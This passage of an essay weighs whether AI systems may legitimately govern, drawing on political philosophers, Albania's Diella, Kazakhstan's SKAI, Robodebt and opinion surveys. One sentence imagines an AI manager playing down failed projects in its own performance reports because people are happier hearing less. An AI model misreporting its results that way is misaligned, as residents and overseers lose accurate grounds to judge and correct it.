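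The 90% vote counts for little on Raz's theory. Consent can legitimize a regime that would otherwise fall just short, but it can't justify one that serves people badly. Critics object that this leaves out a special bond between a government and the people it governs, and Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one. If membership matters, the AI is at a disadvantage because it doesn't share in the community's life by riding the buses or paying the water charge.

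### "What makes you boss?"

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this knowledge gives them a right to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund instead requires that a justification for political power be acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Crazy and vicious views, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, don't qualify, but mistaken views still can. Even if the pope knows God's will, an atheist's doubts are enough to prevent Catholic doctrine from justifying laws that bind atheists.

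The same test applies to better-educated people. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund suggests that educated people could share some other trait that distorts their moral judgment and that nobody has thought to control for. It is enough for his argument that a reasonable citizen could suspect this, and he doesn't claim that it is true.

Donahue thinks the usual objections to rule by the educated don't carry over to AI, but Estlund's suspicion does seem to. Engel and colleagues gave four leading language models three moral dilemmas. In one, pulling a lever saves five people from a runaway trolley but kills a sixth. All four models favored pulling it more than human participants did. In the other two, saving five people required pushing someone off a bridge or sacrificing a patient who would otherwise live. Claude was very reluctant to do either, while the other three models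 were willing. Engel traces such differences to choices that each company makes in training and often doesn't disclose. Reasonable residents who agree that AI is wise about budgets may therefore still disagree about which AI should manage them.

The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He finds "because I know best" a much more satisfactory answer to who should be boss than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

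Estlund's argument rests on more than numbers. If only fairness mattered, he says, the city could choose between two budgets by flipping a coin, since everyone would equally have no influence over the result. Almost no one would accept this, so he infers that a procedure must also have some tendency to find good answers. A jury's verdict can bind people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are better than chance at finding the truth. Likewise, democracy needs to be the most accurate only among the procedures that all qualified points of view can accept. Caplan's charge of circularity is harder to answer, because the argument depends heavily on which views qualify, and Estlund's opening chapter doesn't finish listing them.

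Lippert-Rasmussen argues that Estlund's reasoning doesn't rule out every form of epistocracy, and a limited role for AI seems to be a form it permits. Anyone can compare the AI's forecasts of ambulance times with the actual arrival times. If every reasonable resident can accept the AI's skill at this, a democracy that uses the AI makes better decisions without losing legitimacy under Estlund's test. Residents have no comparable way to check the AI's choice of goals.

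### Could a vote be enough?

Slater imagines an AI called Landru, after a computer in *Star Trek*, whose policies are far better than anything politicians produce. Politicians begin to adopt its proposals routinely, and eventually voters hand it all policy in a referendum. Its laws are excellent and reflect what people want. Landru's supporters can answer the question about the boss by pointing to the referendum, but Slater thinks the arrangement still lacks what he calls authorization.

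Slater compares the public to an employer with an assistant. If the assistant orders new furniture without asking, the employer can feel wronged even if she would have ordered the same furniture. If she has told the assistant to decide everything, she can't claim to be wronged, but she hasn't made the decisions either. Slater argues that a people is autonomous only if it is responsible for how its common life goes, and that a single grant of power long ago doesn't make it responsible for what Landru does today.

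German constitutional law requires a chain of authorization that starts with the people, which is more demanding than a referendum. As Engel explains, voters elect a parliament, and a statute must authorize any interference with freedom or property. The officials who apply the statute must owe their posts to a government that parliament put in office. Private bodies may sometimes exercise public power, but only with a special justification, such as superior expertise. An AI under bounded delegation might fit at the end of such a chain, but one that sets its own goals would be acting on purposes that no parliament had chosen.

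The referendum also has its own problems, starting with what voters understood. John Locke thought people consent to a government just by enjoying its benefits. Estlund replies that people would then be consenting without realizing it, which defeats the purpose of asking for their consent. The city's voters did know they were handing over the budget, though they couldn't know what the AI would do with it. Voters who elect a mayor are in a similar position, but they have a fair idea of what mayors do and can choose another in a few years. Under bounded delegation, voters can at least read the limits. Slater thinks the public also needs the AI's reasons for preferring its policies to the alternatives. Not everyone has to understand them, as long as some people do and can explain them to the rest.

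The outvoted 10% are less of a problem than they first appear, at least for ordinary decisions. Estlund imagines having to pay an unjustly high tax under a law passed after open debate in which others answered his objections badly. He thinks the law still binds him, within limits. The resident might accept this about a water charge a council voted for. But she can campaign against a council and perhaps win next time, and Engel counts this openness to change among the things that keep a democratic government legitimate. Under full delegation, she no longer has a vote on the charge or on any later decision.

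Some supporters might say that her refusal shouldn't count. Estlund observes that a threat can cancel a person's "yes", and asks whether anything could cancel a "no", so that refusing has the same moral effect as agreeing. Perhaps a refusal could be cancelled if it were plainly wrong, as when a passer-by at a car crash won't do what the only nurse there tells him. The resident's case is different because she can be glad to pay for ambulances and still object to letting an AI decide what the city is for.

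### People who never voted

The hardest cases are residents who were unborn or too young to vote when the city made its choice. Slater considers a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru. Someone who was 17 at one vote would then be 67 at the next. Slater gives no exact interval of his own but says the public needs regular votes and more than an occasional say. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson used mortality tables to argue that every law should expire after 19 years, since the dead have no right to govern the living.

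Madison answered that earlier generations also leave improvements, and that people who benefit from them can fairly inherit the debts. This argument works for a bridge, because the children who cross it can owe payments on a bond they never approved and still govern the city. An irrevocable grant to an AI would leave them with good services but no say in how resources are managed. Constitutions also bind later generations, but they usually include a procedure for amendment.

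It's also doubtful that the first generation could make such a grant even for itself. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people can't use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would destroy the freedom that justified leaving the choice to them. Peoples do sometimes give up their existing form of self-government. East Germany permanently dissolved itself in 1990, and few people consider that illegitimate. But East Germans received votes in the country they joined, and voters who permanently installed an AI would receive nothing comparable.

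### Is the AI anyone's superior?

Niko Kolodny and, in other work, Viehoff base the case for democracy on equality. On this view, people don't live as equals if some of them must obey others who have more say. Similarly, if one of two friends always decides where they go because she has better taste, they may have better evenings, but they aren't quite equals. Voting lets citizens settle disagreements without ranking anyone's judgment above anyone else's. This gives the outvoted resident a reason to pay a charge the council has imposed, because if she refused, she would be putting her own judgment above her neighbors'.

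At first sight, full delegation does well by this standard. No resident has any influence over the budget, so all have equal influence, just as with Estlund's coin. The equality objection then applies only if the AI itself is a superior, and Kolodny thinks only individual human beings can be superiors. One might doubt his view if residents began to flatter the AI, treat its word as final and compete for its good opinion, since people behave that way toward a superior. Even then, no resident would be subordinate to another.

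Inequality between people returns if a company can retrain the AI, or if the AI's authority is permanent. Voters who gave it permanent authority would have had more say over the city than anyone born afterwards. An equality theorist could therefore accept the AI but object to the power its founders had over later generations.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The arguments so far have mostly concerned who decides. Danaher is more worried about whether people can follow the decisions. His argument has two premises:

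1. A legitimate decision-making procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems leaves less room for people to take part and understand.

He concludes that relying on such systems threatens legitimacy. He models the argument on Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, with algorithms in place of the wise few. He treats privacy as a separate issue, since a system could use only data that people had freely given and still be impossible to understand.

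One of Danaher's examples is an Amazon warehouse. Amazon's software puts each item on any shelf that has room, instead of grouping similar items as human storekeepers do. This saves space and time. Workers know what the system is for, but they can't find anything unless an algorithm plots their route. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements could do the same to public decisions, until officials can't understand how their own government works.

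To defend the first premise, he considers an algorithm that picks out likely tax evaders. He thinks citizens need to know more than that it does this well. If people subject to coercion are to count as moral equals, they must be able to examine the factors behind a decision, though not every technical detail. This requirement is stricter than Raz's, which a good record could satisfy.

The second premise depends on how hard it is to build systems that people can understand. Danaher gives three obstacles: companies and governments keep their methods secret, machine-learning systems develop rules that nobody wrote, and each algorithm interacts with many others. The premise is weaker now than it was in 2016, because a resident can ask a language model why her branch closed and get an answer in plain English. But the answer may leave out much of what produced the decision, and she may have no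 way to tell.

Danaher doesn't recommend resisting the technology. Blocking it everywhere would be hard and would lose benefits, such as catching tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. Carefully built algorithms might also be less biased than officials. He instead considers four ways to accommodate the technology and finds that none is enough by itself.

| Proposal | How it would help | Danaher's doubts |
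|---|---|---|
| Human review | A person can check and overrule the system | Reviewers may not understand it, and if only experts do, everyone else must defer to them |
| Drugs or implants that improve thinking | More people could follow complex reasoning | Modest improvements wouldn't be enough for systems that use billions of data points |
| Citizens who record officials | People could challenge decisions with evidence | A recording doesn't explain an algorithm's reasoning |
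| A personal AI for everyone | It could explain the other systems | People would depend on its makers and might simply obey it |

On the last of these, Danaher cites the human-computer chess teams of the time, in which a top player could hurt the team by second-guessing the computer too often. He thinks human review combined with some form of enhancement is the most promising answer, but he doubts it will arrive in time.

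Danaher's first premise may be too strict. Hardly anyone reads a whole city budget, and residents rely on auditors, journalists and council staff to tell them what is in it. Danaher acknowledges that such deference is normal and says we should overcome it if we can. But if deference makes a procedure illegitimate, most existing governments are illegitimate too. Otherwise, an AI whose reasoning independent auditors can follow may be no worse than a council. Slater's standard, that some people must understand the decisions and be able to explain them, seems more reasonable.

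### Who owes the explanation?

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply from the London School of Economics, Volkov (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to breach its duties to the public or violate the public's rights. If a city refuses a tenant housing aid, for example, she may have a right to appeal, but she can't use it if nobody will tell her why she was refused. It is hard to say whose rights are violated if nobody can explain the order in which machines sweep the streets.

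Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to have these duties in the relevant sense. If so, the standards philosophers developed for human rulers apply less strongly to them, and anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs new grounds.

Under advice or bounded delegation, people still have the duties. A council that lets an AI decide on housing aid owes the tenant an explanation, even though the AI owes her nothing. Stone and Mittelstadt likewise treat legitimacy as a question about the people in control of such systems. Volkov's problem becomes serious under full delegation, where there may be no such people. The tenant would still have no explanation, but nobody would have failed in a duty to give her one. This is better seen as a reason for a city not to give power over its residents to something that can't owe them anything than as a reason to accept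 the AI's rule. On that view, the voters would have done wrong by handing over the power.

### Does the resident have to pay?

If the AI had only recommended the water charge, none of these theories would excuse the resident from paying, as long as the council was reasonably good at its job, understood the advice and could have rejected it. The council would have imposed the charge, and she could have argued with it.

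All sides also support bounded delegation, but on different conditions. A follower of Raz would not let the AI make decisions about the festival or the botanical garden. Estlund's test would limit the AI to tasks that any reasonable person can see it does well. Slater would want regular votes on the AI's goals, with its reasons made public. Danaher would object to the charge if residents couldn't examine the factors behind it, however carefully voters had limited the AI's role.

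These views disagree about full delegation. An instrumentalist would say the resident should pay as long as the AI does better than any alternative, and on the equality view she has no complaint against the AI itself. For Raz, the answer depends on what the money is for. Estlund would probably take her side, because she can reasonably doubt that the AI knows what the city should value. Slater would agree with her that a single referendum is not enough, but he leaves open whether frequent enough votes on keeping the AI could be.

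There is almost no support for handing these decisions to an AI permanently. On Raz's theory, the AI's authority ends when people would do better without it, even if the city promised otherwise. Even an instrumentalist could defend a permanent grant only if they were confident today that nothing better will ever become feasible.

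## What have governments handed to AI so far, and how do citizens judge it?

Two governments have given an AI a position that people normally hold. Albania named one a minister, and Kazakhstan's state investment fund gave one a vote on its board. Both transferred much less power than the announcements suggested, and far less than the full delegation that the imaginary city's voters approved.

### Albania's AI minister

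Albania announced that its AI would handle public procurement, the process by which a state buys roads, hospital equipment and software. Companies submit bids and officials choose among them, so officials can take bribes in exchange for contracts. Tirana Times describes procurement as one of the country's most scandal-prone sectors, and the European Commission has repeatedly called corruption there a major obstacle to Albania's joining the European Union.

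The AI, called Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use the Albanian government's online services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed it with OpenAI models supplied through Microsoft. On September 11, 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of the new cabinet. According to anticor.world (2025), the AI was to oversee all public tenders and choose the winners. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*).

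If Albania had carried out this plan, it would have been bounded delegation on a large scale. Ministries would still have decided what to buy, but an AI would have decided which companies received billions of euros.

The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so a person rather than the AI held the office's legal powers from the start. Diella addressed parliament from a large screen a week later, and opposition lawmakers banged on their desks until the speaker suspended the debate. In February 2026, the World Governments Summit in Dubai chose Diella from more than 1,500 submissions for a government innovation award. That month, Shehu described Diella as technically still a chatbot, and an Albanian IT expert said there was no public evidence that it had become an autonomous decision-maker.

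A court can't order Diella to pay damages, so the defendants in a lawsuit over its face and voice are all people or organizations. The actor Anila Bisha had licensed hers for the chatbot for one year, and she says nobody told her they would be used for a minister. She asked for €1 million in damages from Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a private company that helped produce the avatar. The government says her claim has no basis.

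### The agency that built it

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors carried out an operation against AKSHI, the agency behind Diella. It led to security measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025).

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarizes later findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur and threatened to kill him to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Authorities have ordered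 the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash.

These are still allegations. By mid-August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two officials and two company owners but had not indicted anyone. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. On August 26 police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure in the group (Tirana Times, 2026).

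The case makes the earlier worry about who can retrain an AI more concrete, though it doesn't show that Diella is corrupt or that an AI would choose winners badly. Rama argued for Diella on the grounds that software can't take a bribe, but the people who maintain it can. If an agency's staff can change how an AI scores bids, bidders have a reason to bribe them instead of the officials who used to choose the winners. One hidden change could then affect every tender in the country, not just those a single corrupt official handles.

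### "Decisions will remain human"

Albania's timetable for using AI in procurement has been hard to follow. In an undated announcement, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister set a target of autumn the following year. On October 7, 2026, the same minister promised a start before the end of that autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*.

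On November 17 Rama presented a new model in which a central purchasing body plans and runs tenders for the ministries. In his speech, which the government's Media and Information Agency published as *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said work was ready to begin on the electronic system that Diella would use. The government still had to build that system more than a year after Diella's appointment.

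The government now says that technology will support every step while people make the decisions. Rama repeated this when he announced a second avatar, Gjoni, which will also work on procurement. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes him as saying that the process won't be locked inside Diella's screen and that losing bidders will be able to check it by hand, page by page.

Albania has therefore moved from promising bounded delegation to planning an advisory role for AI. That makes it easier to say who is responsible for an award, and a paper trail gives losing bidders evidence for an appeal. But the AI's planned role is still large. Rama wants it to analyze risks, help draft the tender documents, and oversee the technical specifications, price ceilings and evaluation of bids. A file on each company would draw on more than 40 public registers, so that businesses no longer have to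 collect paperwork.

Much of a tender can be decided before any bids arrive. Suppose a ministry wants ambulances, and its specification requires a wheelbase that only one manufacturer offers. The official who signs the contract then chooses the winner only formally. If an AI drafts the specification, sets the price ceiling and ranks the bids, the official may have just as little left to decide. How much power people keep will depend on how often they change the AI's drafts and whether they have the time and knowledge to do it.

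Rama also gave figures that weaken the case for needing an AI. He said that tenders negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of all procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year, and that 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. As prime minister, he is reporting on his own government, and a tender with several bidders can still be rigged. But if the figures are right, ordinary laws and officials achieved most of the improvement before AI had any role in procurement.

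### A vote in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan went further on paper by giving an AI a vote. Its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, owns large parts of the country's energy, transport and telecommunications industries. The Times of Central Asia's *Artificial Intelligence Joins Board of Directors at Samruk-Kazyna* (2025) puts the fund's assets at about $81 billion. On October 2, 2025, the fund presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as an independent digital director with voting rights. In Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), the head of the fund's management board called this "a quantum leap" and said people and technology were starting to make decisions together.

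The government, the fund's only shareholder, chooses the directors, and the prime minister chairs the board, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*. The same document lists SKAI as a member from September 26, 2025, the day after a former presidential adviser left the board. Despite the announcement, it doesn't list SKAI as one of the four independent directors.

SKAI seems unlikely to be independent, because it runs on a supercomputer that belongs to Kazakhtelecom, one of the companies the fund oversees. A human director of the fund who relied on Kazakhtelecom in this way would have to declare a conflict of interest and stay out of the vote whenever the board discussed the company. SKAI has no salary or shares to declare, but the people who configure it may have interests of their own. Outsiders have little information to judge it by, and Fergana News noted when the fund introduced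 SKAI that little was known about the network.

SKAI, the AI board member of Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, attended its first meeting in October 2025. Khodjayev (2025), in *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*, had said SKAI would attend that meeting under a testing regime. According to the official account, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, up 75% on the year before, and that it expected the fund to exceed its annual plan by a wide margin. Staff could have calculated the purchase figures with a spreadsheet. The account does not mention SKAI voting.

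Samruk-Kazyna's 2025 annual report, *Годовой Отчет за 2025 год*, says that SKAI had taken part in six board meetings. It describes SKAI as a tool that will help the board make better-reasoned decisions, but doesn't say how SKAI voted or whether its vote ever changed a result. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's official account of a later meeting, *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (2026), covers the results for January to July 2026 and doesn't mention SKAI.

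### When could SKAI's vote be decisive?

Asia-Plus' *Kazakhstan introduces AI network as member of Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors* reported that the board had six human directors when SKAI joined. Suppose that everyone votes, that a simple majority wins and that the chair breaks ties, which is a common rule on company boards. SKAI could then affect the result only if the humans split three to three. The prime minister, as chair, would break that tie if SKAI had no vote, so SKAI would change the outcome only by voting against the prime minister, whose side would then lose four to three.

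The board now has seven human directors, which changes the calculation. SKAI's vote matters only if the humans split four to three and it joins the three. The prime minister then breaks the four-to-four tie, so the result changes only if he was among the three, who would have lost without SKAI. Under these rules, SKAI's vote could change a result only in the prime minister's favor.

Close votes are probably rare on a board whose members all owe their seats to the government. SKAI is likely to have less influence through its one vote in eight than through the information directors rely on, such as how a railroad is performing. The fund is building AI assistants for procurement, finance, investment and four other areas, and plans to merge them into a single SKAI assistant. In 2025 it also tested a system that collects production figures from its companies in near real time, looks for deviations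 and drafts recommendations. The system resembles Chile's Project Cybersyn, but with far better computers.

If SKAI votes for a disastrous investment, the government can remove it from the board, but nobody can fine it or make it repay the money. The people who installed it and the directors who voted with it therefore have to bear the responsibility. Those directors might say they relied on the AI, as directors already say they relied on consultants. The fund could weaken this excuse by publishing SKAI's recommendations and votes, along with the human directors' reasons for following or rejecting them.

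The United Arab Emirates chose a more modest role for AI. In June 2025 it announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet and of the boards of federal bodies and government companies from January 2026. Because the system has no vote, it is clear that humans make the decisions, though it can still shape what the cabinet sees. Residents can't vote the cabinet out, so keeping its human members in charge does little for collective self-government.

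### Robodebt

An automated system can have power over people without holding office or having a vote. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half, was treated as earning A$500 every fortnight, even while unemployed, and so appeared to owe money. They then had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won, but the government neither challenged those rulings in court nor stopped the averaging, so each win helped only the person who had appealed. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000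 people before it abandoned the scheme and refunded what it had collected. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel". Robodebt used simple arithmetic and was neither benevolent nor competent, so it is weak evidence of how well an advanced AI would allocate money. But a better system will also make some mistakes, and people need appeals that can correct the rule as well as the individual case.

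### Who should divide the EU budget?

Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich's *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union* (2020) tested how people judge the use of AI in government budgeting, through an online experiment with 572 people in Germany. Each participant read about politicians, an AI, or both together deciding how to spend the EU budget, and then rated that arrangement on three kinds of perceived legitimacy.

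| Kind of legitimacy | What it concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether citizens can take part and be heard | Politicians alone rated highest |
| Throughput | Whether the process is fair and open | No significant difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI |
| Output | Whether the decisions are good | No significant difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI |

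Participants tended to see the AI on its own as illegitimate. Adding an AI to the existing politicians didn't seem to hurt their view of the process or the results, but it didn't improve it either. This counts against the hope that AI will make the EU more popular by making it more competent.

The participants reacted to a short description without seeing an actual budget, and their answers didn't affect anyone's farm subsidy. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, which made AI familiar to most people, so the results may be different now. In Chugunova and Luhan's Hamburg experiment, most people chose an algorithm to divide real money. The two results are compatible, because letting a program split €9 between two strangers doesn't take away a vote that anyone had before.

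Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *European Tech Insights* (2021), a survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm. That question let people express their irritation with politicians, which fits what Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found in the United States. The 51% may not have thought about who would program the algorithm.

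### Newer evidence

More recent surveys suggest that people distinguish between tasks. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* reports a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 American adults. About seven in ten saw a role for AI in looking for fraud in claims for government benefits, but a majority wanted it to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country. Many Americans seem to accept AI for tasks with a right answer and reject it for choosing goals, which is roughly the distinction between bounded and full delegation. But people who approve of using AI for a task may not approve of every system that performs it. Robodebt, for example, was also supposed to search for benefit fraud.

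In *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey of about 3,500 British respondents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. Many also wanted a way to appeal against an AI's decisions. These answers fit the flower experiments, in which players preferred the rule that came with an explanation.

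In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had participants read about governments delegating work to AI in taxes, welfare and law enforcement. Some descriptions mentioned only that AI made the service more efficient. Others added the risks that people might be unable to understand the AI's decisions, challenge them, or reverse the delegation later. When people read only about efficiency, they trusted the government more but felt that citizens had less control. Both trust and the sense of control fell sharply when they also read about the risks.

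The same person might approve or disapprove of an AI depending on which paragraph they read. People reasonably change their minds when they learn more, so public opinion still has value. But a poll taken just after a government announces faster tax refunds measures a reaction to the refunds, and may be weak evidence of whether people would accept being unable to undo the change.

### Why acceptance is not a right to rule

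Suppose Albania does let Diella choose the winners of tenders, and 90% of Albanians approve. A small construction company that loses a contract can still ask why it should accept the result. It needs to know that the rules were lawful, that Diella followed them and that somebody can correct a mistake. If it can't find this out, Diella's popularity doesn't weaken its complaint, because most of the people who approve will never bid for a contract and may know nothing about this one.

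Approval also differs from authorization. People who tell a pollster they like an AI haven't agreed to obey it, and they may have assumed they could change their minds. Even high approval doesn't meet Estlund's or Raz's conditions for authority.

A ruler can also create the acceptance it cites to justify its rule. Asimov's contented citizens, for example, don't know what the Machines are doing. If an AI manager wrote the reports that residents read about its performance, their approval would partly depend on how well it wrote them. A benevolent manager might play down failed projects without intending to deceive, if it had learned that people are happier when they hear less about them.

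A government can have the right to do things that most people dislike, such as collecting taxes. The German participants who rejected an AI in charge of the EU budget may have done so only because the idea was unfamiliar.

Acceptance still matters in practice. A government that people reject has to spend more on enforcement. People who think an allocation is unfair may hide income or stop cooperating, just as the richer players in the investment game stopped contributing. A drop in acceptance can also alert officials to a problem missing from their own figures.

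A rise in acceptance is harder to interpret. If Wuttke and colleagues had asked only about trust, the news about efficiency would have seemed purely beneficial, and they would have missed that people also felt less in control.

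## Why might good management weaken the ability to self-govern?

People in Wuttke and colleagues' experiment felt a loss of control, but that feeling could have been mistaken. The claim about erosion is that residents would actually get worse at running their city while an AI ran it well. Political writers made this argument about kings and officials long before computers existed.

### Mill's good despot

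According to an old British saying, absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if people could be sure of a good despot. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill responded by imagining such a despot, under whom the laws are good, the judges are fair, taxes are as light as possible and able people fill every post. He noted that this assumes a great deal, since the ruler would need detailed knowledge of every district and would have only 24 hours a day to use it. This practical objection is much weaker against an AI than against a king, because an AI can read every receipt in the city.

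Mill then set the objection aside and asked what would become of the people. He argued that thinking is hard work and that nearly everyone does it only when they expect to use the result. Under a good despot, a few eminent people may offer suggestions, but nobody's conclusions about public affairs change anything, so most people stop drawing them. They still run their homes and do their jobs, but they know government only as someone who has never held a tool knows carpentry. Mill thought they would also stop caring about public affairs, because people become attached to things by doing something for them.

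The claim that people won't make the effort to learn about things they don't control is open to doubt, because football fans know a great deal about teams they will never manage. But few of them could run a club, which fits Mill's point that knowledge stays shallow without practice.

Mill concluded that in an advanced country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because a good despot insists on improving how people do everything, while a bad one may leave them alone once he has his luxuries. Mill also thought that two generations under the mild emperor Augustus had left the Romans too passive to rebel against the cruel Tiberius. A city faces a similar risk if a benevolent AI manages its budget well for thirty years and a company then retrains the AI, because by then residents may have forgotten how to object.

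His historical evidence is weak, however. Besides Greece and Rome, it consists largely of contemptuous generalizations about "Oriental" peoples, so his argument depends on what he says about motivation.

Mill also considered a despot who keeps absolute power in reserve but allows a free press and elected councils. He thought this arrangement would prevent much of the damage but would not last, because sooner or later the public would disagree with the ruler. If the ruler gave way, he would become a constitutional king. If he refused, he would have to suppress the opposition or face a conflict he would eventually lose. An AI with fully delegated authority and an active advisory council would have to make the same choice the first time the council opposed one of its decisions.

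### Why elections may not be enough

Mill's despot faces no elections, but Alexis de Tocqueville had already argued in *Democracy in America* (1840) that elections do not remove the danger. His argument suggests that a city would not be safe even if it voted on its AI every four years. He imagined an elected government that looks after people's security, pleasures and work. He called it a "tutelary power", meaning one that acts as a guardian, and described it as "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, this power keeps people in childhood.

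Tocqueville thought such a people would console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. They would stop being dependent just long enough to vote, then become dependent again. He still considered this far better than the same power held by someone nobody could remove. But he thought an occasional vote, however important, would not stop people from gradually losing the ability to think and act for themselves, and that eventually they would vote badly too.

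Tocqueville also thought that freedom matters more in small affairs than in great ones, because small affairs come up every day. If he is right, the most popular form of bounded delegation has a problem. Sætra, for example, wants people to settle the fundamental values and AI to work out the policies, which would leave residents with the decisions they make least often. A city that wanted its residents to keep practicing self-government might let a neighborhood set its own library hours, even if the AI would set them slightly better.

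Carole Pateman turned these worries into a general theory in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). She wrote that taking part in decisions "develops and fosters the very qualities necessary for it", so a democracy in which people take part a great deal sustains itself. The theory also implies that people who take part less can become less able to do so.

Pateman thought the workplace was the most important place to learn self-government, because people spend so much of their lives there and its problems resemble those of government. If an AI allocated both work inside companies and money inside city hall, people would lose the chance to learn in either place. Consulting them would not replace that chance, since she counted people as participating fully only if they had equal power over the outcome.

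Pateman said the evidence supported the idea that people learn to participate by participating. But much of it concerned "political efficacy", the feeling that one's actions can make a difference. People can have that feeling without being able to read a budget. Pateman also acknowledged that researchers knew too little about organizations where workers shared in both everyday and top-level decisions.

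### Four ways to lose capacity

These arguments involve several processes that require different amounts of delegation. Skills and knowledge can start to fade even when the AI only gives advice. Associations are mainly at risk once the AI makes the decisions, and the loss of public concern comes closest to requiring full delegation. This ordering is inferred from the arguments of Mill, Tocqueville and Pateman, who did not propose it themselves.

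Skills fade when people stop using them. Suppose the city's budget staff used to build each year's plan from department requests, and now they start from the AI's draft. The council still votes, but after ten years the staff may be able to edit a budget but no longer know how to write one. The city could slow this loss by having the staff write their own draft before they see the AI's.

People also stop informing themselves, and a better adviser makes this worse. If a council aide needs 20 hours to check each of the AI's recommendations, and one in five contains a serious mistake, she finds a mistake for every 100 hours of checking on average. If only one in a hundred does, she needs 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, and it would be sensible to spend her time on something else. Under full delegation, she has no incentive to check, because she could not change the decision even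 if she found a mistake.

Associations, such as tenants' unions and library support groups, turn private complaints into demands that officials can't easily ignore. Tocqueville described a cycle in which government takes over what associations do, people lose the idea of joining together, and they then need the government even more. These groups can still lobby the council while the AI only advises, but once the AI allocates money within fixed limits, they have much less to do between votes on those limits. Associations could begin to decline even before then if every resident can take a complaint straight to the AI and get a helpful answer, because nobody would need to find out whether the neighbors have the same problem.

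Concern for common affairs lasts longer, because residents who still choose the city's goals have something to argue about. Mill thought that even minor public duties help sustain this concern. An English shopkeeper on a jury, for example, had to weigh interests other than his own and apply a rule that didn't favor his friends. Mill called this a "school of public spirit". Under full delegation nobody would need to perform such duties, but Tocqueville would expect participation to fall well before then.

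Some AI tools meant to strengthen democracy could also weaken people's ability to govern themselves. Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* argues that nearly all such projects collect citizens' preferences rather than help people develop as citizens. A model can group a thousand people's opinions accurately, or draft a statement that strangers will all sign, without giving any of them experience of governing. A city might then make better decisions while its citizens become less capable of governing, even though the AI never decided anything.

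### A toy model

A small model makes the claim more precise. Its numbers are invented, so it illustrates the argument and is not evidence for it. Let C stand for civic capacity, which starts at 1, and let p be the share of public decisions that people still make. Then suppose that

C(next year) = 0.95 × C + 0.05 × p.

Each year the city loses 5% of its capacity for self-government and regains some through practice, in proportion to p, the share of decisions its people make. If they make every decision, p is 1 and the gain exactly replaces the loss. If they make a tenth of them, capacity falls from 1 to 0.95 + 0.005, or 0.955, after one year. After n years it is p + (1 − p) × 0.95ⁿ, so it gradually falls toward p.

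| Share of decisions people make (p) | Capacity after 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | First year below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.61 | Never |
| 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.45 | Year 25 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.29 | Year 16 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.21 | Year 14 |

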